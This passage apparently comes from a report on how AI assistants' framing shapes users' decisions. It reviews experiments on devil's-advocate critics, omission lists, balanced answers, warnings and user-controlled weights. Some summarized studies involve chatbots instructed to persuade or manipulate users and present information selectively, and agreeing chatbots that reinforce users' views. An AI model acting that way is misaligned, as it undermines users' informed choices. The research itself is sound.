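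The ordinary chatbot probably did better because it could give people the answer. People who take that answer are influenced by the assistant instead of the question's wording, which is an improvement only when the assistant is right. The comparison is also uncertain because more people dropped out when they had to use a chatbot. Without AI, 94% finished, compared with 70% with the compulsory ordinary chatbot and 65% with the reflective one. BIT found that the uneven dropout could, in the worst case, shrink or reverse some of the results.

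### When the critic should speak

A critic that is always on attacks good advice as well as bad. Let $p$ be the share of the assistant's recommendations that are right, $h$ the share of wrong recommendations that an objection stops people from following, and $d$ the share of right ones that it talks them out of. The objections improve accuracy only if

$$(1-p)\,h > p\,d, \quad\text{or}\quad \frac{h}{d} > \frac{p}{1-p}.$$

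The more accurate an assistant is, the more selective its critic needs to be. An objection has to be about 2.4 times as effective against wrong advice as against right advice when the assistant is right 71% of the time, and nine times as effective when it is right 90% of the time.

Srinivasan and Thomason (2026), in *Adjust for Trust*, tried showing objections only to people who highly trusted the assistant. Laypeople answered science questions and doctors diagnosed patients from written descriptions. For each of 30 problems, participants answered alone, saw a simulated assistant's answer, gave a final answer, learned the correct one, and rated their trust from 0 to 10. Doctors accepted 26% of the assistant's wrong diagnoses when their trust was high and 8% when it was lower.

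The objections, which GPT-4o had written in advance, gave one or two reasons why the assistant's answer might be wrong. Some participants never saw them, some always did, and some saw them only when their last trust rating was above 8. At moments of high trust, showing objections selectively reduced over-reliance by 10–23% and improved accuracy by 8–20% compared with showing none. Showing them every time helped less. When the assistant was overconfident, people who always saw objections did worse at moments of high trust than people who saw none. Srinivasan and Thomason suspect that people stop reading objections closely when they appear every time, much as Lee and colleagues' senior did.

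However, the moments of high trust may not be fully comparable. Someone who still rates their trust at 9 after reading an objection to every answer may be more trusting by nature than someone who gives a 9 without having read any. In a separate test, making people wait 10 seconds before answering, with no objection, also reduced over-reliance when trust was high. Some of the benefit of an objection may therefore come from the interruption.

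A trust trigger would also be hard to use outside the laboratory. Srinivasan and Thomason tried to predict trust from earlier answers and outcomes, but the best method had a correlation of only about 0.5 with people's own ratings, so a product would probably have to keep asking users to rate their trust. The accountant also won't learn after each decision whether the assistant was right, so her trust may reflect little more than how fluently it writes.

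A critic that appears only on request is the least annoying, but people who request one probably already have doubts. BIT's optional chatbot is only a rough comparison because it offered general help, not objections. It significantly reduced only the effect of the random number, and it too seemed to make the magazine bias worse.

A rule based on stakes seems to suit the accountant better, because changing jobs is hard to reverse however much she trusts the assistant. The assistant would still have to recognize the stakes. If she asks only whether 20% is a good raise, it may treat this as a quick question about salaries and never call the critic. A safer rule would be based on the decision she is about to make as well as her wording.

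### Committing before the objection

Srinivasan and Thomason had every participant answer before seeing any advice, as did Carro and colleagues in their 2026 experiments on debate and Tsuchiya and Baba in theirs on panels. Since everyone committed to a view first, the results can't show whether doing so helps.

It could plausibly help if the accountant writes "stay, because of the pension" before she opens the assistant. She would then have a record that the assistant's framing did not affect, and could see later whether she changed her mind and why. But people also like to defend what they have said. Nemeth's participants had learned from a first ballot that others agreed with them, and the assigned critic seemed to strengthen their original view.

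The timing of her commitment matters too. A careers app might ask for her provisional choice after the assistant's first answer and before the critic's reply. If that answer opened with the raise, she could commit to a preference the assistant had just given her and then defend it against the critic. To test this, researchers could have some people commit before any advice, some after the first answer and some not at all, and give half of each group an answer framed around growth and the other half one framed around security. Comparing how much the framing changes choices in each group would show whether commitment weakens the frame's influence or strengthens it.

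### Critics that argue inside the original frame

A devil's advocate attacks the reasons given in a proposal, so it can miss considerations the proposal left out. If the assistant recommends the software job because of the raise, the new skills and the company's prospects, a critic can argue that the raise is smaller after tax, that the skills may date quickly and that 40% of such companies close. These objections may be true and useful, but none of them covers the pension, which the assistant also left out.

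Such an objection could even push her towards the job. In the earlier weighted sum, the job came out at +0.4. Suppose the critic persuades her that the raise is worth slightly less, so that the score for pay falls from 4 to 3.8, but three paragraphs about pay increase its weight from 0.6 to 0.65. With security still at −5, the total becomes

$$0.65 \times 3.8 - 0.35 \times 5 = +0.72.$$

She now thinks less of the raise and is more inclined to accept, because the argument kept her attention on pay.

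Like personas on one model, a critic that runs on the assistant's own model will tend to share its gaps. Srinivasan and Thomason's final experiment shows how this can happen. They replaced the simulated assistant with Llama 3.1 8B, a small language model, which answered each science question 10 times and recommended its most common answer. When a participant's trust was high, the system took its objection from a run that had reached the other answer, if there was one. Over-reliance at high trust was 42.4% with this version and 56.4% without any intervention. But if all 10 runs agreed, the participant saw no objection, even if the answer was wrong.

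The same arithmetic applies to a missing consideration. If a model mentions the accountant's early-leaving penalty in a share $q$ of its answers, the chance that 10 separate answers all omit it is $(1-q)^{10}$, which is about 60% for $q = 5\%$ and about 90% for $q = 1\%$. When all 10 omit it, a critic that draws only on those answers can't bring up the penalty, however aggressively the developer tells it to argue.

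A developer could give the critic the accountant's question and documents but hide the first answer until the critic has written its own list of what matters. The critic would compare that list with the first answer before objecting. This is closer to dialectical inquiry, and it requires another model call and some extra reading. To catch gaps that the first model has every time, the critic would need to use a different model or different documents, as a panel would. Researchers could test whether these changes work by giving the critic a growth-framed answer in one run and a security-framed answer in another. If its objections mention the pension only when the first answer did, the critic is still working within the assistant's frame.

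## Making one assistant show what it left out

An assistant, its critic and two debaters could all overlook the penalty for leaving the pension scheme early, and the accountant would then read all their arguments without learning about it. An omission list addresses this by listing, below the assistant's answer, what the answer left out. It takes only a few lines, whereas an opposing case can double the reading. The list would be unnecessary if people could easily spot such gaps themselves.

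### Why gaps are hard to notice

In *Fault Trees*, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) tested this with a diagram of reasons a car might fail to start. The full version had six named branches, such as the battery and the fuel system, and a seventh for "all other problems". Two shorter versions each left out three of the named branches. Participants read that the named branches probably didn't cover every possibility, then estimated how many of every 100 failures belonged to each branch.

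People who saw a shorter diagram should have counted the missing causes under "other". The same researchers reported in *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) how far people did this. The last column adds up what people with the full diagram gave to "other" and to the branches missing from the shorter one.

| Participants | Missing branches | Share given to "other" | Share expected |
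|---|---|---|---|
| Students | Starting system, ignition, mischief | 14% | 47% |
| Students | Battery, fuel system, engine | 23% | 61% |
| Mechanics | Starting system, ignition, mischief | 22% | 44% |

The mechanics averaged about 15 years of experience, but they still gave "other" only half of what it should have received. The groups were small (13 and 16 people), but *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* also found that people who knew more about a subject were less biased by missing branches but still didn't fully adjust for them.

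Many AI answers end with a line such as "other factors may also be relevant", which is equivalent to the "other" branch. The experiment suggests that such a line has little effect, and that people give a missing cause much more weight when it is named.

Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested three possible reasons for this. Missing causes may not come to mind (availability), people may be unsure what belongs under "other" (ambiguity), or they may trust whoever drew the diagram to have included the main causes (credibility). That kind of trust could be a problem for the accountant too, because the more thorough she thinks her assistant is, the more reasonable it seems to conclude that anything it didn't mention doesn't matter.

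The fault-tree experiment measured estimates, not decisions or reliance on advice. Its standard for comparison was the estimates of people who saw the full diagram, and they may have given the named causes too much weight. An omission list could likewise make a minor consideration seem important just by listing it.

People also adjust too little for missing arguments when they know which side the arguments would come from. Brenner, Koehler and Tversky (1996), in *On the Evaluation of One-sided Evidence*, gave students short accounts of six legal cases. Some students read only the background, some also read one side's arguments, and others read both sides' arguments. The arguments added no facts to the background. All the students predicted how many of 20 jurors who had read both sides would vote for the plaintiff. For each case, the researchers reminded students with partial information that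 the jurors had seen more.

Students who had read only the plaintiff's side predicted 12.3 votes on average, and those who had read only the defendant's side predicted 9.5. This framing gap of 2.8 votes is in predictions about other people, not the students' own decisions. Predictions from the background alone averaged 10.3 votes, so the plaintiff's side raised predictions by 2.0 votes and the defendant's side lowered them by 0.8. The gap was larger in close cases where both sides had persuasive arguments, and it grew to 4.9 votes when actors playing the lawyers delivered longer arguments on video.

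Students who had seen one side were slightly more confident than those who had seen both. The range they were 90% sure contained the right number was 10.4 votes wide on average, compared with 11.1 for students who had seen both sides. A one-sided account is more consistent, which may make it feel more certain.

In another experiment, Brenner and colleagues asked half of the students whether they expected the unseen side's arguments to be weaker or stronger than the ones they had read. The gap was 2.7 votes among these students and 7.1 among the rest. The students who were asked rated the unseen side as only slightly weaker, which suggests that the others had neglected that side rather than judged it weak.

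An assistant could easily ask a similar question after a one-sided answer. But the students already had all the facts, and the missing arguments were fairly predictable. Like considering the opposite, such a question could help the accountant remember her pension, but it wouldn't reveal a penalty she had never heard of.

### Building the list

A developer could produce an omission list in five steps:

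1. A second model, a document search or a human expert lists the considerations and options that bear on the question, without seeing the assistant's answer. The developer normally chooses this source, though the accountant could add items of her own.
2. A matching program checks whether the answer covers each item. The developer decides how close a match has to be.
3. The program keeps the items without a match. This step leaves little room for discretion.
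4. A model ranks those items by how much each could change the decision. The accountant's priorities should determine the ranking, but the model's assumptions will determine it unless someone asks her.
5. The interface shows the first few items. The developer sets the limit, and the accountant can ask to see the rest.

Hiding the answer during the first step helps keep the answer's framing from shaping the search, as it would for a devil's advocate. But matching can still hide an omission. If the answer mentions that "benefits vary between employers", a lenient program may count the pension penalty as covered.

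Ranking the omitted considerations depends on the same weights as the decision itself. Suppose the answer left out the pension penalty, which scores −5 for the software job, and a shorter commute, which scores +3. The accountant would give the pension a weight of 0.4 and the commute 0.1, so the pension would change her total by 2.0 and the commute by 0.3, and the pension penalty should come first. If the model instead used weights for a typical young job-changer, perhaps 0.1 and 0.3, the changes would be 0.5 and 0.9, and a list with space for one item would show the commute.

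A missing option needs a different test, which is whether it might be better than every option already in the answer. A counter-offer from the hospital or a later start date could be. If options had a separate space, they would not have to share the same few lines with considerations.

The wording of each item also matters. "You would lose 45,000 in pension rights" is much harder to ignore than "check your pension position", and a company that wanted users to accept its original answer could choose the vaguer version.

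### Estimating how much is still missing

A list can include only what the gathering step finds. Comparing two separate searches gives a rough estimate of how much both missed, using a method that ecologists developed to count animals. They catch and mark some fish, release them, and later catch a second batch. If half of the marked fish turn up in the second batch, that batch probably contains about half of all the fish.

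Suppose one search finds 12 considerations about the software job, another finds 10, and 6 appear on both lists. The second search found half of the first list. If it was equally likely to find any consideration, its 10 items are about half of the total:

$$\hat N = \frac{n_1 n_2}{m} = \frac{12 \times 10}{6} = 20.$$

$n_1$ and $n_2$ are the lengths of the lists, and $m$ is the number of shared items. The searches found $12 + 10 - 6 = 16$ different considerations out of an estimated 20, so about four are missing. If the assistant's answer covers eight, it includes 50% of the considerations found and about 40% of the estimated total.

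The estimate depends on the searches being independent, which is unlikely when the two models are similar. The table shows how the estimate changes if the real total is 20 and the lists stay the same length but share more items.

| Shared items | Considerations found | Estimated total | Missing, by the estimate | Missing in fact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 16 | 20.0 | 4.0 | 4 |
| 8 | 14 | 15.0 | 1.0 | 6 |
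| 9 | 13 | 13.3 | 0.3 | 7 |
| 10 | 12 | 12.0 | 0.0 | 8 |

As the searches become more alike, together they find fewer items but appear more complete. With nine shared items, an answer that covers eight considerations would seem to cover 60% of the total but actually covers 40%. In general, if the second search is $r$ times as likely to find an item on the first list as an item picked at random from the whole set, the formula gives about $N/r$ instead of the true total $N$. With nine shared items, $r = 0.75/0.5 = 1.5$.

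This can happen even if neither model copies the other. Suppose 10 of the 20 considerations are obvious and 10 are obscure, and each model independently lists an obvious one 90% of the time and an obscure one 20% of the time. On average, each list would contain 11 items, 8.5 items would appear on both, and the models would find 13.5 between them. The formula would estimate a total of about 14.2, which implies that less than one consideration is missing. In fact 6.5 would be missing, nearly all of them obscure. The pension penalty could be one of them.

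Lists from very different sources can have the opposite problem. If one search used the pension handbook and the other used the company's accounts, they might share only three items, and the estimate would rise to 40. The estimate also depends on whether the matching program counts "retirement income" and "pension" as one consideration or two.

Even with independent searches, counts this small give an imprecise estimate. A standard small-sample version of the formula puts the total at about 19, with a 95% range from the 16 already found to about 25. An interface that displayed "four considerations missing" would overstate the estimate's precision. Developers could more safely use the estimate to compare sources during testing. They could ask pension advisers to write thorough lists for a few dozen cases, then check how many of the advisers' items each pair of models had found.

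### One answer that covers the reasonable positions

A developer could instead try to prevent omissions by having the assistant cover every reasonable position in its answer. Sorensen and colleagues (2024) call this Overton pluralism, after the "Overton window", the range of opinions people treat as acceptable in public debate. Overton pluralism differs from steering the answer towards a viewpoint the user has chosen.

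Poole-Dayan and colleagues (2026) proposed OvertonScore, the share of perspectives within the Overton window that an answer includes, and ran a study with 1,208 participants. An answer that included three of five reasonable positions on the city's driving charge would cover 60% of them. *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (Stray, Yang and colleagues, 2026) points out that adding a perspective always improves this score, even though longer answers are harder to read and one group's perspective may put off another group.

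An answer can also cover every position and still leave out a consideration. For example, it could argue fairly for both leaving and staying without mentioning the penalty for leaving early.

Stray and colleagues measured whether people on opposing sides approved of the same answers. For each of 20 divisive US policy issues, such as abortion and gun control, they took 10 questions, ranging from neutral to strongly slanted, from Reddit posts. Five models answered every question with minimal instructions. GPT-5.4 also wrote a one-sided answer for each side and a balanced answer. The balanced answer had a short paragraph from each side and a closing sentence about trade-offs and reasonable disagreement.

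The 7,434 participants each stated their position on four issues and rated one answer per issue, without knowing which model had written it. On the approval scale, 0.5 is neutral and 0.75 corresponds to "agree" with the statement "I approve of this AI response". GPT-5.4's answers received these average scores:

| Answer | Approval on the more conservative side | Approval on the more liberal side |
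|---|---|---|
| Default | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| One-sided, conservative | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| One-sided, liberal | 0.47 | 0.75 |
| Balanced | 0.68 | 0.69 |

On average, people approved of a balanced answer only slightly less than one that took their side. The default answers from Claude, Gemini and Llama also scored higher with liberals than with conservatives, while Grok's scored about 0.6 with both.

Stray and colleagues define the most neutral answer in two steps. They first discard any answer if another would please one side more without pleasing the other less. They then choose the remaining answer with the smallest difference in approval between the sides. The balanced answer was the most neutral on 12 of the 20 issues, and no other type was the most neutral on more than three.

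On some issues, balance lowered approval much more. Conservatives' approval was 26% lower for the balanced answer on abortion than for the answer that took their side, and liberals' was 14% lower on moving police funding to social services. Stray and colleagues attribute these drops to people objecting to the answer including the other side at all.

This experiment measured approval, not accuracy, reliance or the influence of framing. Participants gave their positions only before reading an answer, so the results can't show whether balanced answers changed people's positions less than one-sided ones did. One participant wrote of Gemini's default answer on the minimum wage, "I didn't think of it that way before". This suggests that the answer raised a new consideration, but the experiment didn't record whether the participant's position changed.

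The ratings are not a good way to detect omissions either. Participants also judged whether an answer was fair, was biased, summarized the issue well and included their own view. All these ratings correlated strongly with approval, so people seem to have formed one overall impression instead of judging each quality separately. They might also approve of an answer that omitted something they had never heard of.

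### Does a general warning do the same job?

A warning that AI can be one-sided is much easier to provide than a list of what an answer left out, because the same sentence can appear above every answer. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) tested such a warning in two experiments with 3,208 Americans. Before talking to a chatbot about housing policy or another political topic, some participants read that language models can be prompted to persuade or manipulate and may present information selectively. The researchers had instructed every chatbot to change the participant's attitude.

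The warning reduced attitude change by 48% (95% confidence interval: 37% to 60%), but that figure depends on how the researchers averaged their results. When they pooled points on the 0–100 attitude scale instead of percentages, the reduction was 2.1 points, about a quarter of the pooled 8.4-point change without a warning. The reduction was clear in both analyses, but "about half" may overstate it for the topics on which people's attitudes changed most.

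In the second experiment, some participants received only a general warning, while others also learned which way the chatbot would argue. The added information made no detectable difference. Neither group learned which facts or arguments the chatbot would leave out, so the experiment didn't test the effect of listing omissions.

General trust in generative AI fell by 0.8 points on a 100-point scale, which was not statistically significant. This is encouraging, but it doesn't show that the warning made people discount only bad advice. No chatbot in either experiment was meant to give balanced advice, so a warning that made people discount good and bad advice equally would have produced the same results.

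DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, tested how a warning about political bias affects people's response to advice that most experts would endorse. They recruited 2,144 Americans who held at least one view that conflicts with the consensus among mainstream economists, such as the belief that each job an immigrant takes means one fewer for a citizen. ChatGPT, instructed to stay truthful, tried to change that view. Some participants first read that its training data favoured the opposing party's sources, and some of these also saw a photo of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, with a politician from that party.

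The stronger warning, which included a photo, reduced persuasion by 28%, and the version without the photo reduced it by 23%. Without a warning, 34% of people gave up the misconception completely, compared with 22% after the stronger warning. People who saw the stronger warning wrote more and argued more, so they were not ignoring the chatbot. Their general trust in AI chatbots also fell slightly. If the economists are right, the warning made people less likely to accept good advice.

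Another group read that AI systems may still be biased despite their designers' efforts, with no mention of a party. This message had no detectable effect on persuasion, though the margin of error allows for a reduction of up to about 17%. Orchinik and Rand's general warning may have worked better because it raised the possibility of deliberate manipulation, not just imperfect design. But the experiments also differed in their topics and the chatbots' goals, so the wording may not be the reason.

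Warnings about mistakes also have a limited benefit. Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, asked people to classify images of tissue samples for an invented disease, with help from an AI that made systematic errors. People followed its wrong suggestions less often when told that it was wrong 20% of the time than when told that it was right 80% of the time, so the warning's effect depended on its framing. A general warning about errors and bias also helped, but people who had the AI and the warning still made more errors than people who worked alone. The study tested over-reliance on wrong advice and did not examine omissions.

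A list of what the answer left out gives the accountant something specific to consider, rather than a reason to discount the whole answer, as a warning does. Suppose she has a 50% chance of accepting the software job without advice, and an answer about growth raises it to 70%. A warning that halved the answer's influence would leave her at 60%, and she still wouldn't know about the pension penalty. The same warning above an accurate answer that should have lowered her chance to 30% would leave her at 40%. A list item naming the penalty could change her mind without making her doubt what the assistant got right about the raise.

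None of these experiments gave people an omission list, so that advantage is still a prediction. The fault-tree experiment provides the closest support because it compared named causes with a general category, but it didn't involve AI or ask people to make a decision. A direct test could give people an answer framed around growth or security, followed by nothing, a general warning or a list of what the answer omitted. A control group would decide without an answer. Some lists should contain only trivial items. If those shifted choices as much as the pension penalty did, people would be reacting to the presence of a list rather than weighing its contents.

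Disclosure can also make the advice itself worse. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) found that advisors who disclose a conflict of interest may feel freer to exaggerate. An AI developer might similarly print "this answer may omit relevant considerations" under every reply and then put less effort into finding what was left out. A developer that has to list specific omissions must at least look for them, although it could still list only trivial ones.

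## Letting the user set the emphasis

A program that ranks omissions has to estimate how much the accountant cares about her pension, but she could tell it. Designers can let users set the emphasis in three main ways.

| Control | What the user sets | What the system recomputes | What stays fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights on criteria | How much each criterion counts | The totals and the ranking | The criteria, the options and their scores |
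| Viewpoint or persona | Whose outlook the answer takes | Which considerations the answer includes and stresses | The model's knowledge and its idea of that outlook |
| Evidence on request | Which option to examine | The evidence for and against that option | The sources and the rules for what counts as evidence |

Whatever stays fixed can still steer her, however freely she moves the settings.

### Where the recommendation flips

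Suppose the accountant needs a car. Option X is an old car that she would buy, and option Y is a newer one that she would lease. On a scale where 10 is best, X scores 8 on cost and 4 on safety, while Y scores 5 and 6. If safety has weight $w$ and cost has the rest, the totals are

$$X = 8(1-w) + 4w = 8 - 4w, \qquad Y = 5(1-w) + 6w = 5 + w.$$

They are equal at $w = 0.6$. Below that X wins, and above it Y wins.

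An app with a default weight of 0.5 would rank X first, by 6.0 to 5.5. It would be more helpful to tell her that X is better unless safety matters at least one and a half times as much to her as cost. Then she only has to judge whether her weight on safety is above or below 0.6.

Even that may be hard to judge, because a point of safety has no obvious meaning. But the app can express the same threshold in money. Y is three points worse on cost and two points better on safety. If three points of cost represent 1,500 a year, she can decide whether the extra safety is worth that much to her.

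The same method shows how close her job decision was. The software job scored +4 on pay and −5 on security, so if $w$ is now the weight on security, the job's total is $4 - 9w$. The advice changes from accepting to declining when $w$ rises above about 0.44, which is just above the 0.4 that led her to accept.

The threshold's accuracy depends on the scores. If X deserved a 5 for safety instead of a 4, the threshold would move from 0.6 to 0.75. An app could also show how changing a score moves the threshold, especially when the assistant has guessed the scores.

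### Whoever lists the criteria still frames the choice

Now add reversibility, meaning how easily she could undo the choice. She could return the leased car after a year but would lose money reselling the old one, so X scores 2 and Y scores 7. Give reversibility a weight of 0.2, and let cost and safety share the other 0.8 in the same proportions as before:

$$X = 0.8(8-4w) + 0.2 \times 2 = 6.8 - 3.2w,$$
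$$Y = 0.8(5+w) + 0.2 \times 7 = 5.4 + 0.8w.$$

The ranking now flips at $w = 0.35$. If she weights cost and safety equally, Y wins by 5.8 to 5.2, even though X won before with the same balance between them. If reversibility's weight is above 0.375, Y wins however she weights cost and safety.

A designer can also change the result by splitting a criterion. Suppose the app goes back to cost and safety but splits safety into passenger safety and safety for other road users, with the same scores for both and equal default weights for all three items. Safety now has two thirds of the weight, so Y wins. If the app instead split cost into purchase price and running costs, safety would have one third of the weight and X would win.

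The accountant could undo some of this if the app let her add, merge and delete criteria. But she might still need an omission list to find criteria she has never heard of.

### Evidence about an option the user names

An assistant can ask the user which option she wants to examine instead of asking for weights. In *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI! Hypothesis-driven decision support*, Miller (2023) calls this approach "evaluative AI" and explains it by contrasting two imaginary friends. Bluster tells you what to do and then defends the advice. Prudence asks what you are thinking of doing and gives you the evidence for and against it. When Miller surveyed the audience at a talk, only three of more than 100 people preferred Bluster, though the names may have influenced their choice.

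Miller's example is a tool for diagnosing skin lesions. It highlights three plausible diagnoses out of seven, and the doctor chooses one to examine. For basal cell carcinoma, the lesion's location, colour, scarring and occasional bleeding count in favour, while its asymmetric shape, itchiness and recent colour change count against. The tool still influences the doctor by highlighting some diagnoses and not others, even though it makes no recommendation.

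The evidence against an option may matter most. Miller cites a study by Rudolph in which the trainee anaesthetists who did best formed an early opinion and then looked for evidence against it. Those who simply kept an open mind did not do much better than those who stuck to their first idea.

Miller intends the approach for infrequent decisions with serious consequences, which fits a change of job. But he acknowledges that it is unlikely to reduce mental effort and that it doesn't help determine what the people affected value. The accountant's question is largely about values, so evidence alone can't settle it.

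Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, built a version that calculates how strongly each fact supports a hypothesis. The weight of evidence that a fact $x$ gives to hypothesis $h$ is

$$\log \frac{P(x \mid h)}{P(x \mid \text{not } h)}.$$

If 60% of expensive houses have air conditioning and 30% of other houses do, air conditioning counts in favour of "expensive" with a weight of $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$; a negative weight would count against it. Le and colleagues suggest that people may also multiply each weight by how important they consider the fact, which helps when the model has picked up something irrelevant. But how much air conditioning matters for predicting a price is a factual question, unlike how much safety matters to someone choosing a car. Someone who adjusts the weights on factual evidence to suit herself may just get a worse prediction.

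In their experiment, 302 people classified 12 houses as low, medium or high in price. Some saw the model's prediction and the evidence for it, while others saw evidence about all three price bands but no prediction. When the model's prediction was wrong, people who saw it gave the same answer 73.9% of the time, compared with 53.3% for people given only evidence. They also differed from the model less often when it was right (17.8%, compared with 24.4%). People given only evidence made slightly better probability estimates and took about the same time.

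The model was wrong about half of the houses, which favours any display that makes people follow it less. If people behaved the same way with a model that was right more than about 76% of the time, the prediction would cause fewer reliance errors. Evidence can also mislead without a recommendation. In a follow-up where people explained their answers, participants followed evidence that clearly pointed to the medium band for one house, but the house belonged in the high band.

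*An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (Kornowicz, 2024) followed Miller's proposal more closely by hiding the evidence until participants clicked to see it. They estimated how likely each of four people was to earn more than the median income, with a bonus of up to £6 for accuracy. The design did not significantly improve their estimates, and they engaged with the evidence only superficially. Kornowicz points out that Le and colleagues had shown some of their evidence by default, which could have influenced people's answers.

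### A comparison with people who had no AI

*Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (Benk and Miller, 2026) comes closer to measuring an assistant's influence. In the experiment, 290 people judged whether sets of 16 words contained a particular theme. A control group had no AI. The other groups received simulated advice that was right 70% of the time, tools for exploring the evidence, or both.

Accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups, but people who received recommendations needed less evidence before they said that a theme was present. Benk and Miller measured this with the decision criterion from signal detection theory,

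$$c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\left[Z(H) + Z(F)\right],$$

where $H$ is the share of real themes that someone detects, $F$ is the share of absent themes that she wrongly reports, and $Z$ converts each share into a position on the normal curve. A lower $c$ means that she says "yes" more readily. For example, someone who detects 50% of real themes and wrongly reports 16% of absent ones has a $c$ of 0.5. If $c$ fell to 0.3 while her ability to tell them apart stayed the same, she would detect 58% and wrongly report 21%.

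$c$ was lower than in the control group by 0.19 with a recommendation, 0.34 with a recommendation and an explanation, and 0.21 with a recommendation and exploration tools. With exploration tools alone, it was 0.09 lower, which was not statistically significant. The margin of error was about 0.12, so the tools alone could have shifted people as much as the recommendation did. But adding the tools to a recommendation clearly didn't remove the recommendation's influence, so a designer who wants the benefit of evaluative AI probably has to leave the recommendation out.

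These shifts are a kind of displacement, although they come from a recommendation rather than a frame. They aren't necessarily harmful, because people without AI were reluctant to report a theme at all. People with only the exploration tools also took longer, spending 48.5 seconds on each decision compared with 28.9 seconds for people with only a recommendation.

Even when an AI gives a prediction, doctors may value the chance to check it against their own judgement. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (Sporsem, Finserås and colleagues, 2026) followed the development of a system that estimates infants' risk of cerebral palsy from video. The clinicians came to trust the system when a simple graph let them compare its predictions with their own assessments. The study involved three clinicians and nine infants. The clinicians saw each prediction only after deciding on treatment, so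 the study can't show whether the graph improved their decisions.

### People ask for what they already believe

An accountant who wants to leave her job at the hospital could put nearly all the weight on pay, choose an ambitious persona and ask only for evidence in favour of the new job. Each control would work as intended, but she would learn little about the case for staying.

Sharma, Liao and Xiao (2024) found early evidence of this in *Generative Echo Chamber?*. They asked 115 people to research a US policy question, such as whether the government should provide universal health care. Some used conventional web search and others used a GPT-4 chatbot, either with or without source citations. All drew on the same balanced collection of documents. For each person, the researchers subtracted the percentage of queries that opposed the person's existing view from the percentage that favoured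 it. The difference averaged 1.5 percentage points for web search, 15.0 for the chatbot without citations and 16.2 for the chatbot with citations.

These figures are the percentage of queries that supported the user's view minus the percentage that opposed it, so 15% doesn't mean that only 15% of the chatbot queries were confirmatory. Someone who made three queries supporting her view and two opposing it would score 20%. Chatbot users made about 3.5 queries each, so a score of 15% means they averaged about half a query more for their view than against it.

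Web users could also be selective in which results they opened. On average they clicked on 4.48 articles that supported their view and 3.28 that opposed it, a gap of about 15% of the clicks on articles that took a side. Chat may therefore have moved some of this selectivity from the clicks to the questions instead of creating it. The type of search did not significantly affect how people's attitudes changed or how balanced their essays were. But when they later read one new article from each side, chatbot users showed a stronger preference than web users for the one that agreed with them.

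Later research supports part of this account. *The narrow search effect and how broadening search promotes belief updating* (Leung and Urminsky, 2025) reports 21 studies with nearly 10,000 people. People's existing beliefs weakly predicted the slant of their search terms (correlations of 0.13 to 0.34). In one study, 346 students were randomly assigned to search Google for either the health benefits or the health risks of caffeine. Afterwards, 52% of the "benefits" group and 36% of the "risks" group chose a caffeinated drink over a decaffeinated one, so the wording of a search affected a real choice. The studies did not compare how people word questions in chat and in web search, so they don't replicate Sharma and colleagues' main result.

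*In Search of Vivid Deliberation or Reinforcing Echo?* partly challenges that result. In samples of 508 and 533 people, it found only limited evidence that people's prompts to ChatGPT sought agreement, and no evidence that they avoided opposing views. But when another 495 people picked arguments from previews, they favored those that agreed with them. A menu of viewpoints might therefore lead people to seek more agreement than a blank text box would, though the paper did not test such a menu.

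An assistant can worsen the bias in a one-sided request. *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* (2026) reports tests in which AI search agents received a wrong hypothesis from the user before searching a balanced set of sources. Accuracy fell by up to 43.5 percentage points, although the effect varied widely between models. Some models found or opened fewer of the opposing sources, while others opened them and still answered incorrectly. The tests measured the models' answers, not people's decisions, but they suggest that an assistant asked about one option should be required to search separately for evidence against it.

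### Choosing a viewpoint

Sharma and colleagues' other experiment suggests that people who choose a viewpoint they already hold could make more confirmatory queries. They gave 223 people a chatbot that was neutral, leaned towards the person's view or leaned against it. The net share of confirmatory queries was 42.9% with the agreeing chatbot, 15.6% with the neutral one and 12.3% with the opposing one. The opposing chatbot's effect on queries was not significant, although people who used it wrote somewhat more balanced essays.

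People did not rate the agreeing chatbot as significantly more biased towards them than the neutral one. With a setting marked "ambitious adviser", the accountant would at least know why the answer sounds so encouraging. But the researchers assigned the viewpoints, and someone who chooses the viewpoint herself might respond differently.

A steered answer gives the user one frame at a time, unlike an answer that spans all positions. A designer could have the app show two contrasting viewpoints whenever the user selects one, but this would override part of her choice. The app would also need to find a viewpoint that really differs, which is as hard as selecting the members of a panel.

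### Controls that people leave alone

The designer also chooses the default settings, which apply if the accountant never changes them. Suppose 90% of the people using the car app leave the weight on safety at its default. Moving that default from 0.5 to 0.65 would change the recommendation for all of them, even though the app lets everyone choose. If only half left it alone, the designer would still decide what half of the users saw.

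The experiments give some indirect evidence that people do little more than they have to. Sharma and colleagues required at least three queries in their comparison of web search and chatbots, and people made 3.4 on average. Kornowicz's participants made only superficial use of evidence they had to request. These were paid tasks with no lasting consequences, so someone choosing a job might make more effort. Neither experiment offered preset weights, so neither shows how often people would change them.

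Showing the flip threshold partly avoids this problem, because the threshold is the same wherever the slider starts. The app could also ask for her weights before showing any scores. Saved settings need attention too, since an emphasis on growth she chose at 28 could still shape her pension advice at 45.

Showing people what they could ask about also helps. *Can AI Chat Replace Traditional Search?* (2026) reports that people browsing a catalogue of live events explored 1.10 distinct segments on average with chat, 1.87 with filters and 1.62 with both. Chat users also made more requests for events the catalogue didn't contain. The study measured breadth of search, not framing influence, but it suggests that a visible list of criteria could broaden an accountant's questions.

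Reminders seem to have modest effects. In *MetaCues* (2026), cues during AI search made people's queries about music more varied (from 0.28 to 0.34 on a measure of variety). Leung and Urminsky asked some people before they searched how their beliefs might differ if they used the opposite search term. This cut the difference between the "benefits" and "risks" groups from 1.67 to 0.87 points on a seven-point scale. Making people search again did not weaken the link between their original and final beliefs.

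Broadening the answer itself requires less effort from the user. Leung and Urminsky gave 793 people a chatbot that answered their question either narrowly or with several perspectives, within the same 250-word limit. Beliefs about ageing and mental ability were on average 0.58 points more positive after the broader answers. People rated both kinds of answer as similarly useful and relevant. The study didn't test whether the new beliefs were more accurate.

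### Does control protect autonomy anyway?

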